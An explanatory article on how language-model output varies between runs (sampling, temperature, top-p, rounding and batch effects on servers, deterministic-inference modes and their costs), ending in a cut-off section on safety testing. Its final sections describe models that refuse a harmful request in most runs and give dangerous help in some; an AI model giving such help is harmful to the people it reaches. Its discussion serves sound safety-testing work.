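# Software testing's assumption of determinism, and what happens to it when a language model's output varies

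## What software tests assume, and how a language model produces an answer

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it ought to do. Most of the standard methods were developed for deterministic programs, which give the same output every time for the same input and starting state. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give different text when sent the same question twice. Businesses are building these models into work where mistakes matter. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an AI agent, a language model that acts in many steps and uses other software as its tools. Anyone who has to show that such a product is safe starts with methods made for deterministic programs, and some of those methods work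 much better than others on language models.

### The assumptions behind a unit test

A unit test checks one small piece of a program on its own. Suppose a programmer writes a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years, which must also be divisible by 400. The tester runs a unit test once, giving the function the year 1900. The test passes if the function returns the expected result, "no", and fails if it returns anything else.

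One run is enough because the function only does a few divisions on the number, and nothing in that could produce a different answer the second time. A run with 1900 therefore shows what the function will always return for 1900, but not whether it handles 2000 correctly. A programmer who forgot that years divisible by 400 are leap years will get 2000 wrong. Determinism guarantees the same result only for the same input. Testers of ordinary software have always had the problem of untried inputs, and they would have it with a language model even if its answers never varied.

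In *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, a 2016 presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Firesmith and Binder listed what many developers assume about testing. These developers assume that testers can control a test's inputs and starting state, that the system behaves deterministically, and that each input has a single correct outcome, so the same test always yields the same result. A developer writing for Microsoft in 2007 described that last point as a main principle of automated testing, saying that a set of unit tests run many times on unchanged code should produce the same results every time.

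Different testing practices lean on different parts of this, so it helps to split the matter into four assumptions and number them.

1. One run stands for all runs. This is why the tester runs the leap-year test once and writes down a pass.
2. The program has a finite structure against which engineers can measure their tests. The leap-year function contains three yes-or-no questions (does 4 divide the year, does 100, does 400), and the years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 between them take every route through it. A tester who has tried all four knows that no line of the code remains untried.
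3. Changed output means changed software, and unchanged software keeps its output. If the function returns "no" for 1900 in the morning and "yes" after lunch, somebody edited something in between, and the edit is the place to look.
4. Engineers can make a failure happen again. A user who reports a wrong answer for 2000 has given the programmer everything needed to watch the fault occur and to check the repair.

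Assumption 2 depends on someone having written the program's behaviour as code whose parts a tool can count, whereas the other three depend on determinism in some way. Assumption 2 would therefore fit a language model poorly even if the model gave the same answer every time.

### Variation in older software

Ordinary software met these assumptions only in part. *Deterministic Components for Distributed Systems*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU, gives the example of a very simple program that prints the current time. A tester can't write down the expected output in advance, but can read the clock just before the program runs and accept any printed time up to a tenth of a second later. A correct program can still fail this test, because computers sometimes adjust their clocks.

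Programs that do several things in parallel are harder to test. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a fault may show up in only a handful of them. The code is still finite, but the number of ways it can run soon outgrows any set of tests, so assumption 2 starts to fail here too. Firesmith and Binder also list networks, sensors, databases, virtual machines and human operators as sources of trouble, and describe the resulting bugs as rare, intermittent and difficult to reproduce. They distinguish actual from apparent non-determinism, and name as one cause hidden variables, which the tester can't see and which differ between two runs that look the same. The distinction also matters for language models, where the load on a provider's server is one such hidden variable.

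Engineers mostly treated such variation as a defect to remove. In *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests*, Fowler (2011) drew on experience at the software consultancy Thoughtworks to argue that a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails (a flaky test) is useless, because people can no longer tell from a failure whether there is a bug. Flaky tests also make the reliable tests around them less useful, because if ten tests in a suite of a hundred are flaky, people soon stop looking at any failure.

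Fowler's remedies replace whatever varies with something that doesn't. A stub, or stand-in, replaces the clock and returns whatever time the tester has set. Another replaces a remote service and returns prepared replies. Even a random number generator can be replaced with a stub that returns the same value at every call. Fowler also accepts randomised tests to find unusual inputs, and performance tests, whose results vary between runs, but treats both as a different activity from the tests that developers rerun after each change.

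These techniques worked because the variation came from outside the program's own logic. Testers usually don't want to learn about the clock, the network or the timing of threads, and they can replace these with stand-ins and still test the logic. A language model's output varies because of how the model produces the answer. Replacing the model with a stub that returns fixed text would make every test pass without testing the model. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents statistically, Bhardwaj (2026) therefore treats non-determinism as a feature of the system under test that the method has to allow for. Firesmith and Binder had partly anticipated this approach a decade earlier, with vehicles and industrial plant in mind. They noted that a test may have to accept a set of outcomes instead of a single one, and recommended statistical analysis where the desired behaviour is itself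 random.

### Programs with no known right answer

The leap-year test also depended on somebody knowing the right answer for 1900. Testers call the source of the expected answer an oracle. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that there often isn't one, and called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if someone could determine the right answer in theory but only with impractical effort. Many useful programs are non-testable in this sense, since people often write a program because they don't have the answer.

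Weyuker's remedies are partial. A second team can write an independent program to the same specification, and the tester can compare the two programs' outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but if they match, the programs may share a mistake. The tester can also use simple inputs whose answers are known, or check that a result is plausible. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* allows for these limits by defining an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed. Such an oracle can miss a fault or flag correct behaviour as a fault (a false alarm).

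The oracle problem is separate from randomness. A program that computes the trillionth digit of pi is deterministic but hard to check, while one that shuffles a pack of cards gives a different order each time, and anyone can check that all 52 cards are still there. A language model's output both varies and is hard to check. The same query can produce different responses that are equally acceptable, as Huo and colleagues observe, and what counts as acceptable may depend on whether the reader is a product manager or a technical lead. A tester who sees two different texts still has to decide whether either is wrong, and that decision would be just as hard if the model always gave the same output for the same request.

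### From scores to a chosen token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever it has already produced, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

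Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, and lowering it favours likely tokens more strongly. The exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so token i is exp((z_i − z_j)/T) times as likely as token j.

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A different temperature would give different probabilities for the same scores.

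| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling every score, so the leading token goes from 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up to 7.4 times. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software skips the formula and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The usual advice, according to a University of New Mexico tutorial, is to use a low temperature for factual work and code and a high one for brainstorming.

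At any temperature above zero, the software chooses the next token by a random draw, which engineers call sampling. The three probabilities, laid end to end, fill a line from 0 to 1, and the software generates a random number in that range. It picks the most likely token if the number is below 0.67, the second most likely if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third if it is above 0.91.

A generator computes the random numbers used in sampling in a fixed sequence from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a tester who could fix the seed would get the same text again, provided that the probabilities also came out exactly the same. If the boundary between two tokens moves from 0.6652 to 0.6651, for example, a draw of 0.66515 selects a different token.

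OpenAI has offered customers a seed setting, promising a best effort and warning that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, demonstrated the setting by requesting the same story three times with the seed 42. The stories were much more alike than those generated without the setting. Two of them share the sentence in which a tiny point of light suddenly appears, and then differ. According to a user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company has since deprecated the setting in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

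Many services also trim the list of candidates before the draw. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, the software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a chosen threshold, and discards the rest. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. A and B together reach the threshold, so C is discarded. In the earlier three-token example at a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the two leading tokens, whose probabilities total 0.91. Rescaled to add up to 1, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The third token, which had about a one in eleven chance of being drawn, can no longer appear. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a default threshold of 0.999, which removes only the least probable tokens.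 It also lists a cruder method called top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

Testers have less and less control over these settings. Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values make the request fail. OpenAI likewise rejects a temperature setting on GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenAI also warns in its *Create chat completion* reference that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A customer testing one of these products therefore has, in effect, no way to request greedy decoding. The developers Firesmith and Binder describe assumed, among other things, that they controlled the inputs, but here the provider keeps part of that control.

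### How one token changes the rest

Once the software has picked a token, that token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of scores from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many conditional probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t. Every factor depends on all the tokens before it. A different token at position 5 changes the conditions under which the model scores position 6 and everything after.

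Small chances of picking a less probable token add up quickly over a long text. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, much higher than in the example above. The model then picks the most probable token at every step in about 37% of runs for a text of 100 tokens, and in about one run in 23,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. No tokens were drawn at random, but small differences in the server's arithmetic were enough to make the answers vary. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in a particular place. Then 992 of them continued with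 "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". By the end there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers split just two ways at token 103, so nearly all of the 80 texts came from later splits.

Variation has more serious consequences in an agent, whose tokens turn into actions, than in a harmless swap of "New York City" for "Queens". An agent reads its instructions, chooses a tool, reads what the tool returned and chooses again, with each result added to the text that determines the next choice. Huo and colleagues report that runs often exceed 40 steps when an agent is resolving a reported issue in a software project. They describe an agent that misreads an instruction in its first step and builds on the misreading, with no sign of trouble until it ends up in an infinite loop. An agent may also have changed files or called outside services along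 the way, so its environment at step 30 may differ from that of a run that chose better at step 1. Rerunning the model does not undo those changes. Agents are also subject to the older sources of variation, since their tools rely on networks and return incomplete or unexpected results.

### Failure probability

For a deterministic program the question "does it fail on this input?" has a yes or a no for an answer. For a language model the answer is a number. The failure probability of a prompt is the chance that one run of it, under a given serving configuration, produces the unwanted behaviour. The serving configuration is everything about how the model runs: the hardware, the number format, the software version, the way the server groups requests, and the sampling settings. Written as a formula, with c for the configuration, it is

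$$p_{\text{fail}}(x, c) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{unwanted}} P(y \mid x, c)$$

or in words, the total probability of all the answers that somebody would count as failures. Deterministic software is the special case in which this number can only be 0 or 1, so that one run reveals it. That is all that assumption 1 amounts to.

The three-token example shows how much the configuration can change the probability of failure, even when the model and its scores stay the same. Suppose the prompt is a dangerous request and the three tokens are possible first words of the reply. The two highest-scoring tokens always lead to a refusal, and the token with score 0 always leads to dangerous help. The failure probability is 0.09 at a temperature of 1 and below 0.02 at 0.5. It is zero with greedy decoding, or with a top-p threshold of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. A tester who runs the prompt once at a temperature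 of 1, without the top-p threshold, has a 91% chance of seeing a refusal and recording a pass. A service with the same settings that receives 100,000 such requests will give dangerous help about 9,000 times.

The example also shows why a tester should be wary of measuring a model under one configuration and deploying it under another. Greedy decoding makes test results vary less, but a clean result at temperature zero gives no information about a rare token that users will see at temperature 1.

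Bhardwaj builds the same idea into the form of the test. The new test asserts that the output for x meets a stated requirement with at least a stated probability, whereas an ordinary test asserts that the output equals y. The oracle problem remains, because someone still has to judge each output. Bhardwaj's definitions include an evaluator that marks an output as acceptable or not, and if it misses failures, the estimated failure probability will be too low, however many times the test is run. The estimate also applies to only one prompt. A model can have a failure probability near zero on one wording of a request and a large one on another, so untried inputs are still a problem, as they are in ordinary testing.

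### Three sources of variation

When the same prompt gives two different answers, the cause may be sampling, the arithmetic on the server, or a change the provider has made to the model or the product around it. These causes call for different treatment, but they can look identical to someone who sees only the answers.

Sampling is the easiest source of variation to measure. The outputs differ between runs, but they are drawn from the same probabilities, so the probability of failure is fixed and repeated runs can estimate it.

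Server arithmetic slightly changes the probabilities themselves, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on what else the server is processing at that moment. This happens even when the temperature is zero, and Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that results at a temperature of 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". In Firesmith and Binder's terms, this is apparent non-determinism, because customers can't predict the result from their own request, but someone who could see every request on the server could in principle predict it.

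Changes by the provider are different because the software itself has changed, and the tester may not know it. Bhardwaj opens with an imagined company whose agent routes 93% of customer tickets correctly on Monday. By Wednesday the provider has updated the underlying model without notice, the figure has fallen to 71%, and the company learns of the drop from its customers. Testing on Monday could not have caught this, because Monday's runs measured a different model. OpenAI has given customers a partial remedy, a code called a "system fingerprint" that is returned with each answer. It changes when the customer alters the settings of a request or when OpenAI alters the numerical configuration of its servers, which OpenAI said may happen a few times a year. Even with the same seed, settings and fingerprint, OpenAI promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical".

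The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its service for running agents so that compaction, the shortening of a long session's history, now happens in the background. Customers who had changed nothing themselves were running a different system from the day before. When Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, Anthropic lets developers have it rerun on an older Claude model. With that option on, the filters' decision determines which model answers.

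Switching models can also change a default setting without the customer noticing. Anthropic's models have an effort setting, which controls how deeply a model reasons before it answers. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, so a request that doesn't set the effort runs one level higher after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Costs, delays and results change, but no error appears. Anthropic advises customers who make this switch to set the effort explicitly and then rerun their own evaluations.

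## Why the same prompt can give different output at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the server's rounding still varies from run to run. Rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order depends on which other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually far too small to affect the answer, but when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

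### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, like scientific notation. A computer that kept three significant digits would add 1,000, 4 and 4 like this:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

In the first line, 1,004 needs four digits, so the computer rounds it to 1,000 and the first 4 disappears. The second 4 disappears the same way. In the second line, the computer adds the two 4s first to make 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Both results are slightly off the exact total of 1,008, although nothing has malfunctioned. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). This property is called associativity, and floating-point addition doesn't have it. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero,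 added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Storing numbers with more digits makes the discrepancies smaller. Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, and 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

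### How other requests change the order

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. A GPU can process several requests together in little more time than it takes to process one, so a server groups waiting requests into a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and may be as small as one request.

Each operation in the model runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU, and the fastest way for a kernel to add up a list of numbers depends on the batch size. With 200 requests and 100 cores, each core can compute the full sums for two requests. With four requests, that method would leave 96 cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each request's sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. This groups the same numbers differently, as with the two 4s in the second line above.

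Thinking Machines showed this with a single matrix multiplication. They multiplied one row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, but the two answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example was extreme, with terms of up to a million that largely cancelled. Running the same script again gives the same two answers, so the computation is repeatable. But it isn't batch-invariant, because the result for one request depends on the batch around it.

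The batch affects a request's output through its shape, meaning how many requests it holds and how long they are. No information passes from one customer's text to another's. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept the number of requests fixed and changed only the other requests batched with a given one. Under ordinary batching, where the server pads shorter prompts to the length of the longest, that request's output agreed in only about 53% of comparisons.

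Servers also vary how they process a single request. They may split a long prompt into chunks, at a point that depends on how much room is left in the batch, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt that began with the same words. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these variations separately on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. With Llama-3.1-8B and default settings, the scores matched to the last bit in 177 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, 49 of 90 when the chunks changed, and 3 of 14 when the server reused stored results.

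### From a changed score to a different text

Under greedy decoding, a changed score affects the output only if it changes which token scores highest. Qi and colleagues found a case at the 280th token of an answer from the model Qwen3-8B, where one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which put it below another token's. This was the smallest change possible in BF16, where scores between 16 and 32 can only move in steps of 0.125.

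Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities for another flip. In one run, the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In a second run, under a different serving configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first lead, nearly six percentage points, corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the two words' scores under the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts by recording token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They used four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten test questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen prompts, in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They stopped comparing two runs where their tokens first differed, because after that the model would have been scoring different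 texts.

About 90% of the tracked probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the stable ones were close to 0 or 1. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially, and by similar amounts across all the models and processors. A comparison of four Gemma models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, found no effect of model size.

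The formula for the probabilities explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves vary by similar amounts everywhere. If rounding raises one token's score by δ at a temperature of 1 and leaves the other scores alone, the token's odds are multiplied by e^δ:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a δ of 0.125, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.531, while one of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. Rounding therefore has almost no effect when one token is nearly certain to come next, as in the middle of a long word. Outputs from the same prompt tend to diverge where more than one token is likely, and a long text contains many such places.

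The same arithmetic applies to a service that samples at a temperature above zero. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, one possible first word led to dangerous help and had a probability of 0.09. A shift of 0.125 in that word's score would raise the failure probability to 0.10. Rounding noise can therefore change a failure probability slightly, even when nobody could notice the change among the random draws.

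Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how prone a model's output is to vary, without repeating the run many times. The probabilities would show where the output might diverge, but the tester would still have to generate the alternative output and read it to find out whether it contained a failure.

Some differences in output are harmless changes of wording, but others change what the software does. Qi and colleagues ran 188 queries from a public test of whether models call software tools correctly, and changing the batch shape changed the tool call in two of them. A different token at the start of a reply can also turn a refusal into an answer.

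### Thread order or batch size

Many accounts give a different cause, an operation called an atomic add, in which each GPU core adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes. Because the cores work in parallel, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. This would make the output vary even for one person using an otherwise idle machine.

Thinking Machines accept that atomic adds have this effect but argue that language models hardly ever use them when producing text. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, even with many cores working at once and rounding their results. Kernels can usually avoid atomic adds because there are enough separate sums to give each core whole sums to compute. When a kernel does have to split a sum, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order with little loss of speed. By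 their account, a forward pass (one computation of the scores from the text so far) gives exactly the same result if the whole batch is the same. A varying batch would cause the same problem on servers that use other kinds of chip.

Thinking Machines also repeated their Richard Feynman experiment on the same model, Qwen3-235B, with batch-invariant kernels. All 1,000 completions were identical, whereas the first run had produced 80 different texts. This shows that fixing the order of addition removes the variation. It doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations, because the new kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the old ones.

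A cleaner test keeps the ordinary kernels and holds the batch fixed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes one that also fixed the hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs. The results were identical to the last bit, and the paper concludes that inference with the usual software on Nvidia GPUs is deterministic unless it calls atomic functions, which has become rare. When the batch size varied, neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave a request the same result, and batch size stopped mattering when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. This pattern would be expected if kernels switch between a few fixed methods, but unlikely if the variation came from threads finishing in random order.

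Yuan and colleagues still give the older explanation, that thread scheduling determines the order of the additions. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper as an example of the view it rejects. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because they changed the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size between runs, and any of these can change the order of addition even if thread timing has no effect.

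Some evidence also suggests that Thinking Machines' account is incomplete. Qi and colleagues repeatedly ran a single prompt through Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's H100 chip, with no other requests in the batch, and still got two or three different texts. (The flip at the 280th token came from these tests.) The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention software, an Nvidia library called cuDNN. They don't say what inside the library caused it, and they note that finding out would take evidence from the kernels. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, also mentions atomic adds in a sum needed for LoRA, a method of customising a model with a small set of extra weights. The batch-invariant mode replaces the atomic adds with additions in a fixed order.

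The changing batch is the best explanation for most of the variation on a busy server, but some kernels give varying results even when the batch stays the same. An engineer who runs the server can check for this by sending the same request repeatedly with nothing else running. If the output still varies, the batch isn't the cause.

### How far test scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark results by running four models with greedy decoding on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 serving configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the four were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

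The largest spread came from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding, and zero in FP32. On one of the two GPU types, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, depending on the configuration, and 13 every time in FP32.

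AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a spread of 9 points means that two or three answers change between right and wrong. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The same model's spread on MATH500, which has 500 problems, was about 1 point, although its output was no more stable there. In BF16, nearly every MATH500 problem received at least two different texts across the 12 configurations, and these diverged after 65 tokens on average. In FP32, fewer than 6% of the problems received different texts. Most of the difference between 9 points and 1 point therefore comes from the size of the test.

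The two models that don't write out long reasoning had spreads below 2 points on AIME'24. Shorter answers have fewer places where two runs can diverge, but these models also solved few of the problems, about 11% for one and 5% for the other when sampled, so they had fewer correct answers that could turn wrong.

A customer of one service will usually see a narrower range of conditions than those 12 configurations. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load. They sent the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test to a server running SGLang, another popular serving program, eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With greedy decoding and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

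Some of the 33 changed answers became right and others became wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed, and a team that reports only that figure could easily miss them. But unit tests check particular answers, so some would pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon because more people were using the server.

Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also affects results at temperatures above zero, and that tests in BF16 therefore need more repeated runs. Their evidence is mixed. On MATH500, with four runs of each problem at a temperature of 0.7, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied less between configurations in FP32 than in BF16. On AIME'24, with 64 runs, it varied twice as much in FP32 as in BF16, which they attribute to the small number of problems. Random draws probably account for most of the variation at that temperature, with rounding adding a little.

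### Keeping the order of addition fixed

One way to make the output repeatable is to add up each request's numbers in the same order however the requests are batched. Most operations in a language model treat each number separately and need no change. Thinking Machines identified three operations that involve long sums and rewrote the kernels for each.

The simplest is normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size and so has to add up their squares. The batch-invariant kernel always gives a request's whole list to one core. When the batch is small, this leaves many cores idle, but small batches run quickly anyway.

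Matrix multiplication libraries normally select from many methods based on the size of the job. For a small batch, the library may split the sums between cores or use different chip instructions, and either can change the order in which numbers are added. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same method for every size. Thinking Machines' version ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

Attention, the operation in which the model weighs all the earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three. Its sum runs over the whole text, so when the text is long and the batch is small, the kernel has to split the sum to keep the GPU busy. An ordinary kernel varies the number of pieces with the number of free cores, so the boundaries move with the load. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into five of 200 when more cores are free. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces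 instead of the number. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

The rest of the server then has to preserve those boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk and a piece size of 2,048 tokens. By default, the server fills the chunk with the whole first prompt and as much of the second as will fit, which cuts one of the second prompt's pieces after 144 tokens. A longer or shorter first prompt would move the cut. In deterministic mode, the server stops at the last complete piece and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

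SGLang extends the method to temperatures above zero by generating each request's random numbers from that request's seed. Because the scores are also fixed, the same prompt and seed always give the same sample.

### Using more digits

The other approach makes the rounding errors much smaller and leaves the order alone. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but it takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. So they built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32. In their tests on the small DeepSeek reasoning model, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations, and accuracy on AIME'24 didn't change.

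More digits make it rare for rounding to change which token is chosen, but they don't rule it out, so LayerCast can't guarantee identical output as a fixed order of addition can. However, LayerCast also helps when the hardware changes. Batch-invariant kernels don't keep output identical when a model moves from two GPUs to four, because the GPUs add their partial results together, and changing the number of GPUs changes how those additions are grouped. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem that earlier work on batch size left open, and they fix a single order of addition that holds for different numbers of GPUs.

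### What repeatable output costs in late 2026

As of December 2026, vLLM and SGLang each have a mode that fixes the order of addition, and both leave it off by default. vLLM still labels its mode a beta and warns that it may reduce performance, without giving a figure. SGLang's documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists testing and debugging among the main uses, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Only the operator can turn these modes on, so they don't help someone testing a model through a company's hosted service.

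The published costs vary widely, partly because the tests measured different things.

| Measured by | Method | Time compared with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | First version on vLLM | 2.1 times (55 seconds against 26) |
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | With a better attention kernel | 1.6 times (42 seconds against 26) |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.34 times on average |
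| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

The 2025 figures are total times for a fixed amount of work on one GPU with a small model. Xin and colleagues measured the typical delay per token on four GPUs with larger models and simulated traffic, and their highest figures come from servers with a growing backlog of requests. Qi and colleagues found that vLLM's mode takes a little over twice as long as their own method, which is less than 1% slower than ordinary batching in the standard software they tested. The built-in modes therefore often make generation take at least twice as long, and much longer near full load.

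Making output repeatable for one user can also slow down requests from users who didn't ask for it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that when one request in a batch needs the slow kernels, the whole batch has to use them. In their example, one such request cut the server's throughput by 56%. They suggest this may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers.

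Several groups have since found methods that slow generation less. LLM-42 generates text quickly with the ordinary kernels, checks it in a fixed order, and redoes any tokens that don't match. *CoRun* (Zhao et al., 2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but pads every batch to the same shape, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, but output varies because the server chooses between them according to the batch. Detent fixes those choices in advance for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes and nobody adjusts the choices, output stays repeatable, but generation can become up to four times slower. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports using batch-invariant kernels in all stages of training and use with minimal loss of speed.

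An operator who switches on one of the built-in modes should still check that it works for the model in question. Qin and colleagues compared scores under different batches, chunk sizes and cached openings. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison. With Google's Gemma3-4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, the modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of comparison. One cause was an attention kernel whose method depended on the longest text in the batch, so a request's scores could still vary with the other requests. Qin and colleagues built their own server, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to show that such differences can't arise, provided a few trusted parts, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than the default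 modes. Its guarantee also covers only one fixed configuration at a time, so a new chip or a software update can still change the output.

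## How often safety decisions change between runs

Most differences between two answers to the same prompt are changes of wording. Safety testers care more about decision flips, where the model refuses in one run and helps in another. Both sampling and server arithmetic can cause flips, but the evidence so far suggests that sampling causes far more of them. Some apparent flips are errors made by the software that researchers use to label answers, since they can't read tens of thousands by hand.

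### Flips across temperatures and seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of requests that a safe model should refuse, and Larsen added no tricks for getting round safety training. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all.

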